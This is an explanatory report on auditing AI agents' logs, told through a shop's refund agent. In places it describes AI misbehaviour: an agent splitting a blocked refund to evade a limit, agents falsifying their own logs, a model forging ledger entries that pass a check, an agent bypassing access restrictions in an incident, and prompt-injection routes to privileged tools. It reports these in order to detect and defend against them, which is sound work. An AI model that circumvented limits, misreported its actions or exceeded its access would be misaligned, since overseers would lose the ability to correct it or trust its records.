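| Responsibility attribution | Who started it, and who approved it? | share of actions with a complete chain back to a person |
| Evidence integrity | Could someone have altered the record unnoticed? | level 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) |

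A log can do well on one measure and badly on the next. In the run for order A17, the agent looked up the order and refunded 40 dollars. A log that stores only tool names covers both actions, so its coverage is 2/2 = 1. But an investigator also needs the order number and result of each call, and the amount of the refund. The log holds one of three required fields for the lookup and one of four for the refund, an average of

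(1/3 + 1/4) / 2 ≈ 0.29

Missing fields can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the shop requires a person to approve any refund over 100 dollars. If the log omits refund amounts, nobody can tell which refunds needed approval. Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable" and keep it separate from compliance and violation.

Lifecycle coverage matters when an agent retries a blocked action. Suppose an agent requests a $150 refund, a policy check blocks it, and the agent then issues two $75 refunds. A log of only successful calls shows two ordinary refunds. If the log also includes the blocked request, the agent appears to have worked around the limit. A weakness of the measure is that a log with no blocked request could mean either that no request was blocked or that the block wasn't recorded. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but Nian and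 colleagues leave the problem open.

Logs need protection against tampering from the time they are written. Signing an old log today makes later edits detectable, but it can't show that nobody edited the log last month.

A run counts as auditable only if its record meets seven thresholds across the five dimensions. The paper gives no guidance on where to set them, so the shop would have to decide how many missing fields it can accept.

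### A scan, a firewall and a search for lost authorship

Nian and colleagues support the framework with three sets of results, all from tools they helped to build. The first is an Agent Audit report on six open-source projects, including the coding agent SWE-agent. It lists 617 findings, 269 of them critical, and 64% of the total concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, not missing logs. They argue that a project with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but this inference is weak because an agent open to SQL injection could still log every call.

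The number of real flaws is also uncertain. In a separate scan of the OpenClaw assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings (90%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw gives its extensions broad permissions by design. The share of false positives may be much lower for the six projects, but the paper reports no such triage for them.

The second set concerns Aegis, a firewall between the model's tool call and the function that carries it out. Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, searches it for signs of an attack and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and adds a signed entry to a hash chain. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

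False alarms may be a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would block or hold about 12 refunds a day at a shop with 1,000 legitimate ones.

The third set tests what an auditor can recover without the logs. Implicit execution tracing uses secret keys to slightly shift each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words).

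With all agent identifiers removed, the method scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the method did no better than chance if the score counts single choices. The other methods scored well below chance, which suggests a stricter measure, but the paper doesn't define the measure.

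The method can't restore an order number or an amount that nobody logged. The operator also has to turn it on before the agents write anything. It could help a company whose agents pass reports to one another, but it would add little for a shop with a single refund agent.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent tests would strengthen their case. They also haven't yet audited a deployed system on all five dimensions at once.

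### Comparing the log with a second record

The October 2026 sequel, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, moves from single actions to claims such as "our agent logs every refund". A claim is testable only if it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether it holds.

The shop could claim that the log contains every refund the agent issued in March, and test this against the payment provider's list. A short program can compare the two:

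```python
agent_log = {("A17", 40), ("B22", 25), ("D08", 60)}
provider = {("A17", 40), ("B22", 25), ("C31", 90)}

print("not in the log:", provider - agent_log)
print("not at the provider:", agent_log - provider)
```

The program prints the refund on order C31 as missing from the log and the refund on order D08 as missing at the provider. Comparing in only one direction would miss one of these problems. The customer with order D08 may still be waiting for $60 that the log lists as paid.

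The refund on C31 is enough on its own to contradict the shop's claim if only the agent can use the credential that issued it. If the agent and the clerks share the credential, a clerk may have issued the refund. The auditor then can't decide the claim and should name the record that would settle it, such as a separate client identifier for the agent at the provider.

Showing that an agent's log is complete takes more evidence than showing that it isn't. Suppose an agent refunded A17 and B22 in March and logged both. If it had also refunded C31 without logging it, the log would be identical, so no test that reads only that log can tell the two cases apart. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* extends this argument to prove that an agent's own records, even signed and hash-chained ones, can't establish their own completeness if the agent could have left something out.

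The provider's list is incomplete too, because it doesn't include order lookups or any refunds that a policy check blocked before they reached the provider. To check those, the shop would need a record from a point that every tool call must pass through, such as a gateway.

### How often a second record finds the problem

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second record helps. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that runs the agent. They also made one coding tool, aider, falsify its own log in 28 runs, either by omitting the model's reply or by adding a sentence the model never wrote. The log's hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

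Gaps also arise by accident. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. A path check like ReDit's might find the unlogged branch in the code, but it couldn't show which runs had taken that branch.

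Dai and colleagues then tested whether careful readers could notice a false record. They made one change to each of 115 records and gave the altered copies and the originals to three models and a panel of people. For another set of runs, they compared each record with a ledger in which a separate process logs the traffic with the model, the programs started and the files changed.

| Method | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
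|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The alterations were designed to be hard to spot, so readers might catch clumsier ones more easily. The ledger's advantage is still very large, and Dai and colleagues set the comparison rules before those runs began.

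They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. The model found one way to do this, which was to repeat a genuine sentence from the record. All 35 such copies passed because the check tested only whether the sentence had occurred. After a one-line fix that let each genuine item match only once, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

The short refund program has the same weakness. If the agent logged the refund on A17 twice, Python's set would keep only one copy. The shop should compare unique call identifiers instead, which would also distinguish two genuine refunds of the same amount.

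A ledger of model traffic can contain false results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's record. The model traffic then carried the false result, but the ledger had separately logged the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The payment provider's list gives the shop a similar check because it records what happened to the money, regardless of what the agent was told.

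These tests covered five programs on coding tasks of at most seven minutes. They also depended on the operator being honest, since someone who controls both records can falsify both. A copy held by another company reduces that risk. For one set of runs, the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly.

### Refusing to act without a record

A comparison finds a missing entry only after the money has moved. The alternative is to stop the agent from acting until its record is safe. *No Decision Without a Record* measures the cost of doing so with its governance layer, Oathpost. For a refund, the layer works like this:

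1. The agent's software asks Oathpost whether it may run `issue_refund`.
2. Oathpost applies the shop's policy and writes its decision to a hash chain in a database.
3. It waits until the database confirms that the entry is on disk, and only then answers. If the write fails, it returns an error instead of a decision.
4. After an error, the setting `closed` blocks the refund. The setting `open_with_alert` lets it run, but the client first saves a marker recording that the call ran without a decision.

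The study tested Oathpost in 70 runs of 75 seconds each, 65 of which included an injected fault such as a database crash, a full disk or a broken network connection. Clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions, each of which appeared in the chain exactly once.

For comparison, the study repeated the database crash with a setting that confirms entries before they are on disk. Over five runs, the database lost the records of 7 decisions that clients had already received. Every hash chain still verified because the lost entries were the newest. If one of those decisions had allowed a refund, the shop would have paid the customer and kept no record of it.

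The guarantee reduces availability. Oathpost refused 29,166 requests, about 19% of the total, though none in the runs without a fault. During a database crash, about 90% of requests under the `closed` setting got no decision. Customers at the shop would have to wait for their refunds until the database was running again.

It also slows decisions somewhat. At low load, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of responses within half a second, though repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. Even the lowest rate is more than a million decisions a day, far more than a refund desk needs.

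Delay in reaching the database affects Oathpost's speed more than the disk does. With 100 milliseconds added to each exchange between Oathpost and its database, clients received only about one decision per second. Waiting for the disk took roughly 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds during which each entry blocks the next, so the less safe setting would save little time. All the measurements come from one laptop, and the system's developer also wrote the tests, so the speeds in particular may not carry over to other installations.

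Oathpost's chain lists decisions, which may differ from what the agent did. In the tests, 4,548 decisions arrived after the client library's two-second limit, and another 287 were in the chain although the client got no answer. Under `closed`, a refund approved too late would not run, but the chain would still list it as allowed. The shop would need the provider's list to see which refunds took place.

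`closed` is the better choice for `issue_refund`, because a customer can usually wait an hour for money and the shop may never be able to explain an unrecorded payment. For an agent that triages emergency calls, refusing to act could do more harm than a gap in the log. Oathpost's default is `open_with_alert`, so a shop that never changed it would keep paying refunds during an outage and have only the markers as a record of them.

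### Finding failures before, during and after a run

A team with reliable records still has to find the failures in them. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automatic methods find them with the evidence available at each stage.

Before a run, there is only the configuration. The question at this stage is whether an agent has more permissions than its task needs, such as a refund agent that can also delete accounts. Zhao and colleagues compared five static rules, which they combined into one, with a language model acting as judge, Llama 3.3 70B. The baseline flags every permission as excessive. The table gives F₁ scores for 1,187 configurations from six sources:

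| Source | Flag everything | Static rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n, a workflow tool | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| SWE-agent | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| InjecAgent, a security benchmark | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| Synthetic configurations | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
| All | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

The rules found 91% of the excess permissions, but only about half of the permissions they flagged were excessive, compared with 43% for the baseline. The narrowest rule, for privilege escalation, was right 81% of the time but found only about 1% of the excess permissions.

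The highest scores are the least informative. In the InjecAgent data, the tool that the task needs always comes first, so a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest gets a perfect score without reading any names. In the synthetic configurations, the researchers added the excess permissions themselves. Among the other four sources, the static rules beat the baseline only for CrewAI and n8n, and the labels there come from two other language models. The judge beats the rules by a small margin on average, but the rules do better for two sources.

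The configuration can't show whether a particular run will fail, because that depends on what happens during the run. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested several methods for predicting failure from the first part of each run. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 376 coding runs, one method scored 0.81 using the first quarter of each run. But a simpler model that used only the run's size and event counts scored 0.79, since failed runs tended to be shorter.

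No method reached 0.70 on 660 runs of airline and retail tasks, even with the complete trace. The refund agent's work is much closer to these tasks than to coding, so the shop shouldn't count on such methods for an early warning.

After a failed run, an investigator wants to know which step went wrong. In a test on 126 failed runs, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of eleven models, identifying the same step as human labellers 45% of the time. The best method without a language model scored 21%, and random guessing scored 12%. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests.

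The gap is narrower if the investigator accepts a shortlist. The method without a language model ranked the right step in its top three in 61% of cases, compared with 67% for GPT-5.5 and 75% for DeepSeek-R1, the best model on this measure. A team could use the cheaper method to choose which three entries to read first.

None of these tests covers missing log entries. The judges evaluate the trace as recorded, so if the decisive tool call is missing, as it might be in a SWE-agent record, even a perfect judge can't identify it.

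### Two ways of grading what an agent did

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the skills it declares. AgentTrust generates messages that fall within those skills, clearly outside them, or just beyond their edge. For the refund agent, these might be a request for a refund, a request to book a flight and a question about last year's refund totals. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 1. AgentTrust then looks up the agent's tool calls in an MLflow trace and adjusts the score:

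| What the trace shows | Effect |
|---|---|
| No violation | the rating stands |
| A declared tool used for a request outside the agent's skills | the rating for that test is halved |
| No tool call where the agent normally makes one | the rating for that test becomes 0 |
| An undeclared tool | the agent's whole trust score becomes 0 |
| A tool that returned an error | no effect on the score |

Suppose a tester asks the refund agent to change a delivery address. The agent declines, but the trace shows that it first called an undeclared tool, `update_customer`. The answer alone would get a high rating, but the undeclared call reduces the agent's overall score to zero, even if it passed every other test. Red Hat reasons that after one such call, none of the agent's other results can be trusted.

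A language model judges whether each tool fits a declared skill, and the penalty is so severe that a single wrong judgment could erase the score of a well-behaved agent. Red Hat warns that the model may share the agent's weaknesses and that the tests may never trigger a legitimate but rarely used tool. Rodoshi gives the second problem as a reason to analyse code instead of relying on test runs. The post includes no error rates for AgentTrust.

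Missing records can also distort the grade. If the trace loses one call to `look_up_order`, the agent appears to have answered from memory, and the rating for that test drops to zero. If tracing never captures tool calls, there is no normal pattern to compare against, and undeclared calls go unrecorded too. The shop would do better to check that the trace contains a known tool call before relying on the score.

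Google Cloud grades individual events instead. Its Agent Engine Threat Detection service reports "Execution: Local Reconnaissance Tool Execution" when a process inside an agent's workload runs a program that gathers system information, such as network settings, active processes or mounted file systems. In documentation from December 2025, this finding has medium severity because it suggests that an attacker is looking for further weaknesses but doesn't show that they have exploited any.

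Every finding of this type gets the same grade, so a developer who ran the same program while debugging could presumably trigger a medium finding too. Google attaches the finding to the affected agent and records the program's path and arguments. If someone had tricked the refund agent into listing the server's processes, the shop would know which program ran but not which customer's message led to it. Google therefore instructs the investigator to look for related findings and check the agent's logs.

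## How severe is a missing audit trail?

Google assigns the same severity to every event of a given type. Scanners for missing logs also assign one fixed severity per rule, but the severity they give a missing log varies widely from scanner to scanner.

### From LOW to CRITICAL

The table compares their grades. The last row comes from a worked example in OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a method for grading flaws in agents.

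| Check | What is missing | Grade | Scope | Effect on a score or build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESLint, *require-audit-logging* | a logging statement before a model call | LOW | one model call | none until a team turns the rule on |
| Warden, callbacks | a callback manager | MEDIUM for LlamaIndex, HIGH for LangChain | probably one file | belongs to a dimension worth 5 of 235 points |
| Drako, COM-001 | all eight logging names | HIGH | every Python file | deducts 8 of 100 points, but fails no build by default |
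| Drako, GOV-001 | configured audit logging | HIGH | probably the project | the same, if it counts as a vulnerability |
| Warden, audit logging | audit logging for tool calls | CRITICAL | the project | deducts 2 of 235 points |
| AIVSS example | reliable logs from several parallel agents | High (8.3) | the deployed system | left to the organisation |

A finding's severity label is a poor guide to how much it lowers the score. Warden's CRITICAL finding deducts 2 of 235 points, or about 0.9 on a scale of 100, whereas Drako's HIGH finding deducts 8. Even losing every point for Log Hygiene would lower a Warden score by only about 4.

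Some scanners don't grade a missing audit trail. *aisecscan*, which checks the configuration of AI coding assistants, lists 27 rules, and none reports a missing log. Its roadmap mentions AIVSS's category for untraceable agents, but the checks planned for that category cover shared credentials and permissions.

### When CVSS gives a missing log zero

The ESLint rule's documentation supports its severity grade with a score from CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, published the current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, in 2023. It divides scores into Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above). The base score combines how easily someone can exploit a flaw with its impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

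The previous version, 3.1, is easier to work through by hand. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives these formulas for a flaw that affects only the system containing it:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

base score = min(impact + exploitability, 10), rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four values describe the attacker's route, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another user must take part. If the impact is 0, the base score is 0, however easy the flaw is to exploit.

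The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that the database's staff don't score flaws without any impact, because a published vulnerability must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. A missing log seems to affect none of these, since it reveals no data, alters none and stops no service. On that view, it wouldn't qualify for the database.

FIRST defines integrity as more than the accuracy of stored data. A flaw also harms integrity if it lets users repudiate critical actions, meaning deny having taken them, and the specification lists insufficient logging as a cause. A missing log therefore scores zero only if it doesn't let anyone deny a critical action.

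FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives the example of a system with several administrators, one of whom lets an attacker in using only their normal privileges. Without a log, nobody can establish which administrator did it. The guide attributes the integrity impact to CWE-778 (insufficient logging) and cites CVE-2019-8124, a published logging flaw in the online-shop software Magento.

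The refund agent could create the same problem. Suppose two clerks can give it instructions, and one gets it to refund a friend's order that arrived in perfect condition. If the clerk denies this, the payment provider's list shows the refund but not who asked for it. For an attack over the network with an ordinary account, no special difficulty and no other user, the exploitability is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

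The base score then depends on the integrity impact:

| Integrity impact | Impact sub-score | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None |
| Low | 1.41 | 4.3 | Medium |
| High | 3.60 | 6.5 | Medium |

Choosing the row takes judgement because FIRST's descriptions of "low" and "high" are mostly about how much data an attacker can modify, which fits a missing record badly. Low seems right for a refund desk that pays out 40 dollars at a time, but high would be easier to defend if one refund could be 40,000 dollars.

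CVSS 4.0 replaces the formula with a ranking by experts. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and ranked them with the Elo method used in chess. A lookup table gives each group a score, and a small adjustment separates the combinations within it. OWASP's example, an easy network attack by an ordinary user with a low effect on integrity, scores 5.3. By default, the calculation also assumes that attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

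Anyone who publishes a CVSS score is supposed to publish the chosen metrics with it, so that others can check the result. The ESLint rule's page omits them for both of its scores, 4.0 and 5.3. The 5.3 matches the CVSS version 3.1 score for a low integrity impact when the attacker needs no account, but that may be a coincidence.

A base score also leaves out the shop's own circumstances. FIRST lets users replace any base metric to reflect their existing protections. If a gateway reliably records every refund and who requested it, the shop can set the integrity impact to none, and the adjusted score is zero.

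### Calculating an AIVSS score

OWASP designed AIVSS on the principle that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary flaws. The latest version, 0.8, came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score B and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

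AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation. The defaults are T = 0.97 and M = 1.00.

These are reasonable factor scores for the original refund agent:

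| Factor | When it scores 1 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | the agent acts in production without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | it has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | plain-language requests directly drive its tool calls | 1.0 |
| Context | broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | its behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1.0 |
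| Opacity | nobody can trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | its memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | it can take on different roles while running | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | it belongs to a complex group of agents | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | it can change its own tools or code | 0.0 |

The agent gets half a point for tools because it has only two, one of which can move money. It gets half a point for persistence because it keeps the conversation only until the run ends. The sum is 5.5. With OWASP's base score of 5.3 for a missing log, the result is

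5.3 + (10 − 5.3) × 0.55 × 0.97 ≈ 7.8

That is High, slightly below the 8.3 in OWASP's example, which has a factor sum of 6.5. But another assessor could defend a different value for almost any input. Each row below changes the original calculation in one way:

| Change | AIVSS | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | High |
| Opacity scored 0, because the missing log is already the flaw | 7.4 | High |
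| Language and context scored 0, as in OWASP's example | 7.1 | High |
| Attack only theoretical (T = 0.50) | 6.6 | Medium |
| Partial mitigation (M = 0.83) | 6.5 | Medium |
| No impact under CVSS (B = 0) | 5.3 | Medium |

The third row reflects an ambiguity in the method. OWASP's scoring guide bases the language score on the agent, and plain-language requests certainly drive the refund agent's tool calls. But in its example, OWASP scores language 0 because a code fault, not anyone's wording, causes the logs to go missing. The two readings give scores that differ by 0.7 points.

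The threat multiplier suits missing logs poorly. OWASP sets the default close to 1 because attackers can quickly turn a demonstration of prompt injection into a real attack. A missing log needs no exploit, since it helps anyone who misuses the agent. An assessor could choose 1.00 for that reason, or 0.50 because no exploit exists.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. A flaw with no impact scores 0 under CVSS, but the refund agent's abilities raise the score to 5.3. Any harmless finding in this agent would therefore be rated Medium if someone entered it into the formula. AIVSS needs a rule like the one in CVSS 3.1, which sets the score to 0 when there is no impact.

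OWASP advises users to compare ratings and ignore decimals within a rating. This is sensible, but it makes the boundaries between ratings more important. With the default multipliers, a missing log scores 6.9 (Medium) if its factors sum to 3.5 and 7.1 (High) if they sum to 4.0, so half a point on one factor can decide whether a team treats the gap as urgent.

### Two incidents, read both ways

The argument for a low grade is that nobody can break into a system through a missing log. An attacker needs some other flaw, which is the source of the damage. In the Australian incident, a complete log would not have stopped the OpenAI agent from bypassing the access restrictions, so a team with time for only one fix should have strengthened those restrictions. OWASP's scores partly support this view, because 8.3 is the second-lowest among its ten worked examples.

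The argument for a high grade is that a missing audit trail makes it harder to respond to a break-in. Services Australia took 84 days to learn of the access, whereas staff at the UK AI Security Institute contained their agent within an hour. OWASP warns that without a clear trail investigators face a "forensic black hole" and can't respond to an incident at all. That is too strong for the refund agent, since the payment provider's list would survive, but the shop might still not be able to tell why the agent paid or who asked it to.

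Neither incident shows how much logging itself mattered. An unread log would also explain the Australian delay, and the British staff were running a test and presumably expected trouble. The incidents support the narrower point that quick detection limits how long an agent can go on doing harm.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a customer's trick makes the refund agent pay out a wrong 40-dollar refund every hour. If the shop notices after the first one, it loses 40 dollars. If it notices after 84 days, it loses

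84 × 24 × 40 = 80,640 dollars

The trick causes the loss in both cases, but the lack of a usable record may account for most of its size.

CVSS can't express well how a missing log makes another flaw worse. When an attacker uses several flaws together, FIRST lets analysts score them by combining the easiest route in with the most serious impact of each kind. The SQL injection in the shop's `find_orders` tool already has a high impact on integrity, so adding a missing log with a low impact on integrity leaves the combined score unchanged, even though the shop may now take months to discover an attack.

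There is a case for a low grade because a missing audit trail does little harm by itself, and for a high grade because it can make other failures worse. How much worse depends on how much harm the agent can do before anyone notices, so it makes little sense to give the gap the same grade in every agent.

### Grading by what the tool can do

*How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection* (Krishnegowda, 2026) describes agentic-guard, a scanner that takes this into account for a different flaw. It looks for agents that have both a tool that reads untrusted text, such as email, and a privileged tool, with no human approval in between. An attacker could hide instructions in the text that make the agent use the privileged tool.

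The severity of a finding depends on how powerful the privileged tool is and whether its effects can be reversed, which Krishnegowda writes as "privilege × reversibility". The finding is CRITICAL if the tool runs shell commands, HIGH if it sends email, and MEDIUM if it writes files. In the scanner's list of tools, `read_email` has a privilege of 1, while `send_email` has a privilege of 2 and is irreversible.

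Krishnegowda doesn't give the thresholds between grades. For illustration, suppose a reversible action counts once and an irreversible one twice, with products of 1, 2, 4 and 6 meaning LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and CRITICAL. With assumed privileges of 3 for the shell and 2 for writing files, this reproduces the three published grades and extends to the refund agent:

| Tool | Privilege | Reversibility | Product | Grade |
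|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_shell` | 3 | 2 | 6 | CRITICAL |
| `send_email` | 2 | 2 | 4 | HIGH |
| `write_file` | 2 | 1 | 2 | MEDIUM |
| `issue_refund` | 2 | 2 | 4 | HIGH |
| `look_up_order` | 1 | 1 | 1 | LOW |

The refund counts as irreversible because the shop can't simply take the money back from the customer. A missing log would be rated HIGH for the refund and LOW for the lookup, which matches most people's intuition. These ratings also fit FIRST's definition of integrity, which refers to critical actions. A disputed refund is a critical action for the shop, while a disputed lookup usually isn't, so CVSS 3.1 would score the refund's missing log 4.3 and the lookup's 0.

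AIVSS separates these cases less well. If the agent could only look up orders, it would score 0 for tools, and 0 for autonomy because it could no longer commit any action. The factor sum would fall to 4.0 and the result to 7.1, which is still High. An assessor would also have to lower the CVSS base score to get a clear difference.

However, LOW may be too lenient for `look_up_order`, because reading can also do harm. If someone tricks the agent into revealing a thousand customers' orders, the shop can't undo the disclosure, and without a log it can't tell which customers to warn. Krishnegowda's scheme grades the tool that acts and treats tools that read as possible sources of hostile text. Counting disclosure as irreversible doubles the product to 2 and raises the grade to MEDIUM.

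The two tools also differ in what other records exist. The payment provider has a list of the refunds, but no outside company lists the lookups, and the shop's own database may not record reads. A good grading scheme would therefore include a third criterion, whether another record could replace the missing one, which might slightly lower the grade for `issue_refund`.

The scanner agentic-guard has no logging rule, so running it on the refund agent would not settle any of this. It also doesn't support CrewAI, so the shop would have to scan the version for OpenAI's SDK. Even then, it would miss the most dangerous tool in the project, `issue_refund`, if the tool's name and description matched nothing on the scanner's list. Krishnegowda ran agentic-guard on nine open-source codebases and inspected the findings, but has not yet measured its precision and recall on labelled code.

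A scanner's maker would also have to decide whether to grade the agent or each of its tools. Xygeni's rule for missing input guardrails, *Tool-invoking agent without input guardrail*, is a workable model. It reports one finding for each unguarded agent that has at least one tool, and lists the agent's tools with the finding. Xygeni gives every such finding high severity, so an agent that only looks up orders gets the same grade as one that pays refunds. A logging rule could keep this structure but grade each finding by the agent's most dangerous unlogged tool.

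Grading a missing log by the agent's tools would also help with baselines like Drako's, which hide the finding once a team has accepted it. Adding `issue_refund` to an agent that only looks up orders would raise the finding from LOW to HIGH. A scanner that compared grades with the accepted baseline could then report the increase and stop the build before the agent issued any unrecorded refunds.
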